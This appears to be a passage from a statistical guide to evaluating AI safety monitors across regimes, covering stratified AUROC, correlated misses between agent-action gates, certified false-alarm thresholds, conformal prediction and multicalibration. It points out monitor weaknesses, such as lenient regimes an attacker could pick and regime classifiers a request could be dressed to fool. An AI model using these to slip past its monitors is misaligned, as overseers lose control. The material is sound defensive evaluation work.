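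2. Choose the strata before seeing any results, preferably conditions that the operator can recognise before acting. For a study of surgical videos, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, fixed their groups, thresholds and tests and recorded digital fingerprints of 34 files before they downloaded the test labels.
3. Count the bad and good cases in each stratum. AUROC needs at least one of each, and a strict false positive rate needs many good ones. With 50 good cases, a single false alarm is already 2%. With 1,000 good cases and ten false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR still runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.
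4. Report AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR, with intervals. A single threshold for all strata shows what the monitor will do in use, though its FPR may then vary. A separate threshold in each stratum shows how well the score could detect bad cases there. If several cases come from one question or user, the intervals should come from resampling whole questions or users, because such cases aren't independent.
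5. Only then give an average, and put the worst stratum next to it.

### Which summary answers which question

An equal-weight average describes performance in a typical regime, which is useful when the future mix of regimes is unknown. A traffic-weighted average describes performance over an expected mix. The weights should be each regime's share of the bad cases for the true positive rate (TPR), and its share of the good cases for the false positive rate (FPR). The worst-case figure describes performance in the regime where the monitor protects least, and it matters most when an attacker can choose the regime.

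Each of these summaries can favour a different monitor. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 hallucination detectors on seven datasets and reported AUROC separately for each dataset. The table summarises three detectors' results on GPT-5.4's answers. TopK uses token probabilities from several sampled answers, Von Neumann entropy uses differences in meaning between those answers, and Stacked Spectral is a trained classifier that uses both. The middle column assumes a hypothetical office where 70% of the traffic is financial summaries and each of the other six datasets supplies 5%.

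| Detector | Equal-weight average | Mostly financial summaries | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.695 | 0.607 | 0.560 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.647 | 0.714 | 0.538 |
| Stacked Spectral | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.625 |

Each detector is the best of all 13 in one column, but the margins are uncertain. On every dataset, the leading detector's confidence interval overlapped at least one other detector's, and Stacked Spectral's worst result comes from only 30 questions.

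A worst-case figure also tends to be too pessimistic, because the lowest of several estimates is usually low partly by chance. If a monitor has a true AUROC of 0.80 in each of ten strata, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will average about 0.72. The evaluator should measure the apparent worst stratum again on new cases before drawing conclusions from it.

### An AUROC of 0.932 from five cases

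*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four small models' answers to 50 questions from each of three domains, 600 answers in all. The highest AUROC in any domain was 0.932, for self-consistency on commonsense questions, where only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinations.

The bootstrap confidence interval runs from 0.883 to 0.976, but it reflects only five hallucinations, because a bootstrap resamples the cases already collected. A sixth hallucination that scored in the middle of the correct answers would lower the AUROC to 0.86, below the interval.

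All five hallucinations also came from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, because the other three made no errors on these questions. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.778 on SmolLM2's 50 answers. For the overall AUROC to be 0.932, it must have correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs of a SmolLM2 hallucination and another model's correct answer. Most of the overall result therefore reflects a difference between models within what looked like a single stratum.

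The ranking of methods also depends on how the results are summarized. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own answer, has a higher pooled AUROC than self-consistency (0.688 versus 0.638), but self-consistency scores higher (0.686 versus 0.627) when each usable combination of model and domain counts equally. Cherif attributes this reversal to the small commonsense stratum, but self-consistency would still average about 0.67 without it. The pooled figures are less informative because hallucination rates ranged from 2.5% to 93% across the domains. A rule that ignored the answers and ranked them only by domain would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far above any of the six methods.

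Testing more strata raises the chance of a false discovery. If a signal is useless in 20 independent strata, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes 0.5 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so a few well-chosen strata are better than many small ones. If a stratum has too few bad cases, the report should list it as unmeasured, since including it in an average would hide the missing measurement.

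### Testing whether the sign changes

An AUROC above 0.5 in one stratum and below 0.5 in another may be due to chance. A more direct test fits a logistic regression in each stratum g:

log[P(bad) / P(good)] = α_g + β_g s,

where s is the monitor's score. The intercept α_g allows for different base rates. A positive slope β_g means that risk rises with the score, and a negative one means that it falls. The score must have the same scale in every stratum. Here is an invented result:

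| Stratum | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.61 to 1.79 |
| B | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.39 to −0.21 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.08 to 1.28 |

To compare two independent strata, the evaluator divides the difference between their slopes by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For A and B this gives 2.0/0.42, or 4.7, so the slopes clearly differ. Their intervals also lie on opposite sides of zero, so the signal reverses between A and B. For A and C the result is only 1.6. The slope is significant in A and not in C, but C is too noisy to establish that the two slopes differ. With many strata, a likelihood-ratio test can compare a model with one shared slope to a model with a separate slope for each stratum. A significant result shows that the slopes differ, but not that the sign changes. A straight slope can also miss a risk that is high at both ends of the scale, so a plot is a useful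 check.

*HalluScan* shows the danger of reversing a score without such a test. Three of its six methods appeared to rate correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinations, so Cherif reversed their scores in every domain. For semantic entropy, this raised the AUROC on commonsense questions from 0.30 to 0.70. On the scientific questions, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original would have had 0.55. The smaller class had so few cases that the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 0.13 for the commonsense questions and 0.08 for the scientific ones, so the correct sign is not established for either domain. For a method that checks answers against retrieved documents, the pooled AUROC was 0.454 after the reversal and would have been 0.546 without it.

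### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel method

Sometimes the question is whether two yes-or-no variables are related at all once the strata are taken into account. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) method, which dates from the 1950s, answers it by comparing cases only within each stratum and then combining the results. Let stratum i have n_i cases: a_i flagged bad ones, b_i flagged good ones, c_i unflagged bad ones and d_i unflagged good ones. The common odds ratio is

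OR = Σ(a_i d_i / n_i) / Σ(b_i c_i / n_i).

A value above 1 means that flagged cases are more often bad, and a value of 1 means no association.

The invented flag that looked useful only after pooling makes a good test. It caught 2 of 38 errors in the easy regime and 360 of 410 in the hard one. From the pooled counts, the odds ratio is 6.03. The CMH odds ratio is

(1.728 + 18) / (3.528 + 27) = 0.65,

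which correctly shows that flagged answers are safer within the regimes. The accompanying test compares each a_i with the number expected if the flag were unrelated to errors. The expected numbers are 3.8 and 369, so the flag caught 10.8 fewer errors than expected. Squaring this shortfall and dividing it by its variance under chance, 25.1, gives 4.65. If these were real data, the p-value would be 0.03.

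Yang applied the method to gates that check an agent's actions before they run. Developers often stack several gates and assume that their errors are independent. If they were, two judges that each miss 10.5% of dangerous actions would both miss 1.1% of them. Two such judges both missed 5.2% (29 of 560). The test actions came from three collections of unequal difficulty, so pooling them could have created the association between the judges' errors.

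| Pair of gates | Pooled odds ratio | CMH odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 48.47 | 43.43 | below 0.001 |
| Haiku and Opus | 15.18 | 12.82 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 8.56 | 7.48 | 0.005 |
| Fixed rules and Opus | 0.86 | 2.18 | 0.17 |
| Fixed rules and Sonnet | 0.72 | 1.74 | 0.30 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the two gates tend to miss the same actions. Stratifying by collection barely changed the results for pairs of judges, so differences between the collections don't explain their shared errors. For two pairs that combine a judge with 174 fixed rules, the odds ratio rose from below 1 to above 1, but neither value is statistically significant. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in one collection and about 6% in the others, so differences between the collections strongly influenced the pooled odds ratio.

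Three strata can't remove every difference in difficulty, because each stratum contains both easy and hard actions. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how difficulty and misses are defined.

The CMH method also detects reversals poorly, because it combines the strata into one number. If the odds ratio is 4 in one stratum and ¼ in another of the same size and make-up, the common odds ratio is exactly 1. A Breslow-Day test checks whether the strata share an odds ratio. In Yang's data, the odds ratios did not differ significantly between strata for nine of the ten pairs of gates. The exception was GPT-5.5 with Opus, where the provider had served two versions of Opus in uneven proportions across the collections.

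### When the pooled figure is the right one

Dividing data more finely doesn't always give a more accurate result. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the choice between the pooled and the stratified result can't be made from the numbers alone, because it depends on what causes what. If sex affects both who gets a treatment and who recovers, the comparison should be made within each sex. Suppose instead that the same counts came from patients grouped by blood pressure after treatment, and that the treatment works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would then remove part of the benefit, so the pooled result is the right one.

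Pearl's back-door criterion turns this into a rule. When estimating the effect of X on Y, an analyst can safely stratify by a variable Z if X doesn't affect Z, directly or indirectly, and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry associations that X didn't cause. Stratifying by more variables doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Pearl describes a model in which the association reverses each time the analyst adds another variable, and only some of the resulting estimates are correct.

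The rule applies directly to whether escalating flagged cases prevents errors. It applies less directly to detection, since a monitor's score doesn't cause the harm it predicts. An evaluator should still be wary of any stratum that depends on the score or the outcome.

Suppose a useless monitor gives half of 1,000 cases a high score, and 20% of cases are bad at either score. Staff review every high-scoring case, and users report every bad case. The reviews and reports together cover 500 high-scoring cases, of which 100 are bad, and 100 low-scoring cases, all of them bad. On these 600 cases, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.25, which makes it look strongly reversed, although its AUROC on all 1,000 is 0.5. The apparent reversal arises because the evaluation includes only cases with a high score or a bad outcome.

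Task length can cause a similar problem. On the GAIA research questions, failed agent runs were about twice as long as successful ones, and some may have been long because the agent was already failing. If so, grouping runs by their final number of steps would partly sort them by outcome. The final number is also unknown when the monitor runs, unlike the number of steps taken so far.

Strata can also be defined by a variable too similar to the score being evaluated. Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same level of agreement among six answers, so self-consistency, which measures that agreement, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This comparison can show what other signals add to agreement, but it can't be used to evaluate agreement itself.

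A low AUROC in one stratum doesn't prove that the monitor has a defect there, even if the stratum is well chosen. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose half the cases in one regime have a 90% risk of being bad and half have a 10% risk, while in another regime the risks are 60% and 40%. A monitor that scores every case by its exact risk has an AUROC of 0.90 in the first regime and 0.60 in the second, and no monitor with the same information could do better. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the cases so that the groups have similar inputs before comparing them. Comparing several monitors within one regime also helps show whether a monitor is poor or the regime is hard.

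### Finding regimes that nobody labelled

Evaluators can report results only for the strata they know about. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an overall AUROC of 0.87. Its AUROC was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 on patients without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the good overall figure came mostly from patients doctors had already treated.

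They tried three ways of finding such groups:

- An expert lists the possible subgroups in advance and labels them. In hip X-rays, this revealed that a model with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. It can't reveal a subgroup that the expert didn't think of.
- An expert looks through the model's errors for patterns. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem this way, but rare subgroups are easy to miss.
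- An algorithm groups images that have similar features inside the model. On the chest X-rays, 17% of images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

Later methods are meant to make the groups easier to find and explain. *CASPER* (2026) describes Domino as a method that clusters errors using features shared between images and text, then looks for a phrase that matches each cluster. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by concepts that people can name, but it needs a suitable set of concepts and an extra model trained on them.

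A more basic problem is that clusters of a network's own features may miss failures caused by differences in how an image was taken. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages the network to ignore irrelevant variation, including these differences. Hospital records don't necessarily help, because failures don't always follow the recorded categories, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes.

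Choosing carefully which cases people label can reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to recognise groups of online comments, and requested labels mainly for comments on which the classifier was unsure. A few hundred labels were enough for groups defined by identity, such as comments about women. Groups defined by readers' reactions were harder. For comments that drew a "disagree" reaction, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504, while simpler classifiers needed at least 1,000 labels to reach 81% to 83%. The dataset already defined all these groups, so the experiment shows how few labels a classifier needs to learn a known group. It did not test whether a classifier would discover an unknown one.

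A search for high-error groups will always find some, if only by chance. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding error groups in object detection, treats each proposed group as a hypothesis and tests it statistically. A simple version of this safeguard is to search half of the data for groups and measure each group's error rate on the other half.

### Better ranking, worse errors on disputed cases

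Sometimes the hidden regime consists of cases on which experts disagree. In keyhole gallbladder surgery, a surgeon should expose the surrounding structures clearly enough to identify them before clipping anything. This condition is called the critical view of safety. Xiang and colleagues studied a monitor that analyzes the surgical video and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to check again. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and the majority rating became its label. A video is "disputed" if the majority found the view insufficient but one expert accepted it.

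The researchers set the threshold to confirm 10% of insufficient videos by mistake, and then ran the monitor once on 300 test videos:

| Insufficient videos | Falsely confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 17 of 199 | 8.5% |
| Disputed | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| All | 25 of 238 | 10.5% |

The overall rate is close to the target, but the rate for disputed videos is about twice as high. The test included only 39 disputed videos, so the 95% interval is wide (9% to 36%) and the test alone is weak evidence. The rate was almost the same, 20.7%, for the 135 disputed videos in the development data.

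A better monitor may make this worse. Across 11 versions in development, those with a higher AUROC tended to confirm fewer clear videos by mistake but more disputed ones. If the threshold keeps the overall rate at F, and a share π of insufficient videos is disputed, then

disputed rate = [F − (1 − π) × clear rate] / π.

With F at 10% and π at 27%, cutting the clear rate from 6% to 3% raises the disputed rate from 21% to 29%. A more accurate monitor gives clear failures lower scores, so the threshold must drop to keep the overall rate at 10%. The lower threshold adds false confirmations on videos that look nearly sufficient.

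Xiang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the monitors differ only in how much noise they add to the experts' judgement. The evidence from real monitors is less certain. The rank correlation between AUROC and disputed errors was +0.89, but its interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two monitors did worse, confirming 12 of the 39 disputed videos while the other confirmed 8.

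The labels complicate the result further because a panel of three can disagree with the larger pool of experts. In a model fitted to the votes, a majority of the pool would also reject 56% of the disputed videos that a monitor of realistic accuracy confirms, compared with 23% for a perfect monitor. As monitors improve, a larger share of these false confirmations are cases on which experts genuinely differ. Nobody can tell during an operation which videos a panel would dispute, so limiting errors on them requires using labelled disputed cases to set the threshold.

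## Setting thresholds for each regime

When a monitor's false alarm rate differs between regimes, the operator can keep one threshold for all traffic or set one for each regime. Separate thresholds correct for scores that shift between regimes, but they can't help where the scores no longer distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones. Where the ranking is reversed, the operator must find out whether high or low scores indicate danger before setting a threshold.

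### One threshold or two

Suppose a monitor runs in two regimes, A and B, that supply equal amounts of traffic. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both, but the mean is 0 in A and 1 in B. With a shared threshold t, the overall false positive rate is

½[1 − Φ(t)] + ½[1 − Φ(t − 1)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. Setting this to 5% gives a threshold of about 2.34. The monitor then flags 1% of benign cases in A and 9% in B. Thresholds of 1.645 in A and 2.645 in B give 5% in each.

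The effect on detection depends on the scores of the harmful cases. For the table, we assume that harmful scores also have a standard deviation of 1 and that both regimes have the same number of harmful cases.

| Mean harmful score (A, B) | Thresholds (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2.34, 2.34 | 1%, 9% | 37%, 75% | 55.6% |
| 2, 3 | 1.645, 2.645 | 5%, 5% | 64%, 64% | 63.9% |
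| 3, 3 | 2.34, 2.34 | 1%, 9% | 75%, 75% | 74.5% |
| 3, 3 | 1.645, 2.645 | 5%, 5% | 91%, 64% | 77.6% |
| 3, 3 | 1.83, 2.50 | 3.3%, 6.7% | 88%, 69% | 78.5% |

In the first two rows, every score in B is one point higher than in A, and separate thresholds catch more harmful cases with the same number of false alarms. In the other rows, only the benign scores differ between the regimes. Separate thresholds still raise average detection there, but equalising the false alarm rates cuts detection in B from 75% to 64%, so an attacker who can choose the regime would move to B.

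Separate thresholds are also less affected by changes in the traffic mix. If B's share of benign traffic grows from 50% to 80%, the shared threshold's overall false positive rate rises from 5% to 7.4%, even though nothing has changed within either regime. An operator who needs a single threshold can weight the calibration data (the cases used to set it) to match the expected mix. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends this weighting to a mix estimated from a new sample, whose cases need regime labels but not harmfulness labels.

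### Why equal false alarm rates may be the wrong goal

The last row of the table has unequal false positive rates and the highest average detection. If 20% of the cases scoring exactly at the threshold are harmful in one regime and 5% in the other, the operator can lower the first threshold a little and raise the second, catching more harmful cases with the same number of false alarms. This stops helping once cases at the two thresholds are equally likely to be harmful. An operator who wants the most detections for a fixed number of false alarms should therefore equalise the risk at the threshold rather than the false positive rate. If harmful cases become more common in one regime, the operator should lower its threshold, which raises its false positive rate.

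*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts rain for ten days in each of two cities, with a daily chance of 80% in the first and 20% in the second. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50% would give false alarms on both dry days in the first city, a false positive rate of 100%, and on none of the eight dry days in the second. No better forecast was available, because nothing distinguished the dry days from the wet ones beforehand.

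Equal false alarm rates across regimes make more sense when the false alarm itself does the harm. If a monitor wrongly blocks 9% of harmless users who write in one language and 1% of those who write in another, the first group can fairly object, even if the overall detection rate is higher. Equal rates also make sense when each regime has its own review team with a fixed capacity.

### Certifying a threshold from benign scores

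Whichever goal the operator chooses, they have to estimate the false positive rate from a limited sample. Picking the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the benign cases in the sample leaves no margin for sampling error, so the true false positive rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 benign cases. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

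Their alternative uses only the ranks of the benign scores. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of m benign scores and flags only cases that score strictly above it. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if none of the m scores fell in the top 5% of the benign distribution. Each score misses that region with probability 0.95, so all of them miss it with probability 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the limit holds, the operator needs

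0.95^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The minimum is therefore 59 benign cases. A 10% limit needs 29, and a 1% limit needs 299.

With more data, the operator can use a lower threshold. If it sits at the r-th highest score, the true rate exceeds a limit α only when fewer than r of the m scores fall in the top α of the distribution. The probability of this is at most

Σ_{j=0}^{r−1} C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^{m−j},

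where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The operator takes the largest r that keeps the sum at or below 5%. The next table does this for a 5% limit, with harmful scores two points above benign ones. The last two columns give the median outcome.

| Benign cases | Certified threshold | True FPR | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest score | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | second highest | 1.7% | 45% |
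| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 59% |
| Distribution known exactly | 1.645 | 5.0% | 64% |

With the bare minimum of 59 cases, the guarantee costs more than a third of the detections.

Certifying four regimes separately takes 4 × 59 = 236 benign cases, and each certificate then has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the four samples are independent, the probability that all four certificates hold could be as low as 0.95⁴, or 81%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of regimes, leaving 1.25% for each. Each regime then needs at least ln 0.0125 / ln 0.95 = 85.4 cases, which rounds up to 86, or 344 for all four.

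These counts are of independent alarm units, so if an alarm stops the whole task, 59 messages from six tasks count as only six units. The benign cases must also come from the same distribution as future traffic, which no calculation on the calibration sample can confirm.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied this kind of certification to activation monitors in four settings. The first uses the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, LASR, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. On AgentDojo, it predicts whether a prompt injection will succeed, and on ST-WebAgentBench, whether an agent will fail at a task in a web application. The table shows the results on test data for monitors that combine activations with the visible text.

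| Setting | Benign calibration units | FPR and TPR with a 5% limit | FPR and TPR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The false alarm limits held in the first two settings, and adding activations improved detection. At the 5% limit, monitors that used both text and activations detected 64% and 72% of the bad cases, compared with 38% and 61% for monitors that used only the text. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate Gao had required.

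On AgentDojo, three monitors exceeded the certified 10% limit on false alarms. The monitor that used only activations flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.0017. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but AgentDojo builds them by pairing user tasks with attacks, so cases that share a task may behave alike and the true probability is probably higher. A change between the calibration and test tasks is still the most likely explanation, but it didn't affect every monitor in the same direction. A fourth monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, raised no false alarms at the 10% limit and detected only 10.5% of the bad cases.

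The false positive rate also varied between groups of tasks. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms on 75 benign cases, a rate of 2.67%. Both were among the 14 benign cases from Slack, a messaging program, which made the rate there 14.29%. Two alarms placed at random among the 75 cases would both fall in Slack about 3% of the time, but nobody had singled out Slack in advance, which weakens the evidence for a real difference. The result justifies collecting more Slack cases but doesn't prove that the monitor performs differently on them. The certificate wouldn't rule out such a difference, because it limits the false positive rate for all benign cases together.

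The AgentDojo test had 38 bad cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The exact 95% confidence interval for the 18.7% rate is 10.6% to 29.3%. The experiment shows that these thresholds, set on the calibration tasks, did not hold on the test tasks, but it does not show how large the excess would be elsewhere.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but the benchmark supplied only 23 independent benign units, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false positive rate. The procedure therefore set an infinite threshold, which meant that no case could trigger an alarm. Gao records this as an abstention rather than a false positive rate of zero.

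More calibration data would address only the last of these failures, because it can't make harmful cases score higher than benign ones or make old tasks resemble new ones.

### Group-wise conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that also works from ranks. Given n benign calibration scores, it assigns a new case with score s the value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1),

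and the monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. The method assumes that the new benign case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then as likely to hold any one rank as any other, so its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%.

A 5% limit needs only 19 benign cases here, because the lowest possible p-value with 19 cases is 1/20. This is fewer than 59 because the guarantee is weaker, limiting only the average false positive rate over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 cases, the probability that the operator's threshold has a true false positive rate above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

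An average over all traffic can also hide a failing group. In Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a 5% error rate is made up of 10% for men and 0% for women, and both have reason to object to the figure. The group-wise version counts only calibration scores from the new case's own group:

p = (1 + number of scores in the group at or above s) / (1 + number of scores in the group).

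Within each group, the probability that a benign case triggers a false alarm is then at most α. This method, in which each case belongs to exactly one group, is called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the example with regimes A and B, its thresholds approach 1.645 and 2.645 as the calibration data grow.

The guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups within a group, or traffic that has changed since calibration. It also doesn't ensure detection, since a monitor that assigns random scores satisfies it. The number of groups can also grow quickly. Four domains and three length bands make 12 groups, which together need at least 228 benign cases for this average guarantee and 708 for separate certificates at 95% confidence.

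*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the ordinary version on email filters. The researchers used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then compared these with thresholds tuned the usual way on a separate validation set.

| Scoring model | Distinct scores | FPR and TPR, usual threshold | FPR and TPR, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
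| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Sampling error probably doesn't explain Claude's 4.0%, because the validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails. The usual method probably placed the threshold on a score that many emails shared and flagged all of them. If so, flagging only scores strictly above the threshold would have fixed most of the problem without conformal prediction. The conformal rule handles ties safely, but it can't split them. GPT-4o's next available threshold gives a false positive rate of 1.5%, so the operator has to accept 0.1% and miss nearly half of the bad emails. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly varying GPT-4o scores for each email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the model detected 73.2%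 of bad emails at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

Their results also support setting a separate threshold for each group. With a threshold set on legitimate Enron emails, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron emails when its threshold was set on SpamAssassin. The rate stayed below 1% in the other three reported tests on a new source, so a change of source doesn't always break the limit.

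Language-model systems already use separate thresholds for different groups. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from drug labels and radiology reports. The system sets a threshold for each combination of domain and category, accepts extractions that score above it, and sends the rest to a person. The stated guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% or 10% of accepted facts are wrong, depending on the domain. But the system uses the lowest threshold that meets this limit on the calibration data, without allowing for sampling error. Tong and colleagues showed how often an equivalent rule for false positives exceeds its limit.

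### Why no guarantee covers every input

A guarantee for each individual input would be stronger than a guarantee for each group, but Vovk and others proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. Their results concern methods that predict a range, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose a method is guaranteed to be right 95% of the time for every patient, whatever the data look like. If patients differ on a continuous scale, so that no two are exactly alike, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

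Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker guarantee that requires 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without specifying the groups. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% accuracy overall. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of people, so even if they all fall in one group with 10% of the population, that group's error rate is at most 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one, so the ranges remain far too wide.

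A monitor with a fixed threshold either flags a given benign input or doesn't, so its false positive rate on that input is 100% or 0%. A 5% limit for every input would therefore rule out false alarms altogether. If the monitor flags 5% of benign traffic, the flagged inputs and an equal number of unflagged ones form a group with 10% of that traffic and a false positive rate of 50%. To meet a 5% limit in every possible group of this size, the monitor can flag at most 0.5% of benign traffic. In the earlier example with harmful scores two points above benign ones, detection would drop from 64% to 28%.

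The operator can avoid this problem by naming a limited set of groups in advance. Barber and colleagues suggest groups of people similar to the individual in question, and show that the guarantee becomes harder to provide as the set of groups becomes more complex. The operator can't use the same calibration scores to choose the groups and then certify them. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (2024) explains that this can break the guarantee, because the groups then depend on the calibration cases but not on the new case. Choosing the groups on separate data prevents this.

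### Multicalibration

Conformal methods control how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, instead makes the score itself a trustworthy probability in many groups at once. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

|v − P(bad | score = v, case in S)| ≤ α,

where α is now a small tolerance. Among medical questions with a risk score of 0.2, about 20% should turn out bad, and the same should hold among long questions with that score. The groups may overlap. The formal definition makes an exception for combinations of group and score that contain very few cases.

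An algorithm can turn an existing score into a multicalibrated one in repeated small corrections:

1. Search for the group and score level where the score differs most from the observed rate of bad cases, giving more weight to larger sets of cases.
2. Replace the score of those cases with the observed rate.
3. Repeat until every remaining difference is within the tolerance.

Correcting one group can introduce errors in an overlapping group, which a later step then has to correct. The process still ends, because each correction lowers the Brier score (the average squared difference between the score and the outcome) by the share of cases affected times the square of the gap.

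*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) applied the method to scores that estimate whether an answer from Qwen3-8B is correct. Calibrating by topic left errors that cancelled out within a topic. On computer-security questions with a score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, even though the average scores of the two sets differed by less than a percentage point. An operator who sends answers below 70% to a reviewer would have accepted both sets. Correcting the scores for the type of reasoning would send the set with 50.0% accuracy to review.

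Adding reasoning-based groups to the topic groups cut the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four question sets. The error also fell in a test on detecting unsafe responses. These results show that the probabilities improved on average, but they don't show how many more unsafe responses a monitor would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

Multicalibration suits the goal of equal risk at the threshold. If a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk in every regime, one shared threshold on the corrected score flags cases at the same risk everywhere. Multicalibration doesn't equalise false positive rates, as the rain example shows. It also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking within a group. If the collection contains only the regimes, a monitor can satisfy the definition by giving every case its regime's average risk. The guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the collection.

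The number of labelled cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups but steeply as the groups shrink. In a simple version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number needed by 64, although they also prove a better bound.

### When the system misidentifies the regime

Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify each case's regime. Suppose a classifier sorts cases into A and B and misclassifies 10% of each. A benign case from B has a 26% chance of raising a false alarm when it is tested against A's threshold of 1.645. The false positive rate in B therefore rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 26%, or 7.1%. In A it falls slightly, to 4.5%. If the classifier misclassified more than about 19% of B's cases, B would have more false alarms than under the original shared threshold.

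Errors in the other direction, where the classifier mistakes A for B, lower detection. With harmful scores two points above benign ones, the monitor catches 64% of harmful cases in A, but only 26% of those misclassified as B. An attacker who can make a request look like B's traffic gets the more lenient threshold, so the classifier, like the monitor, needs to withstand attack.

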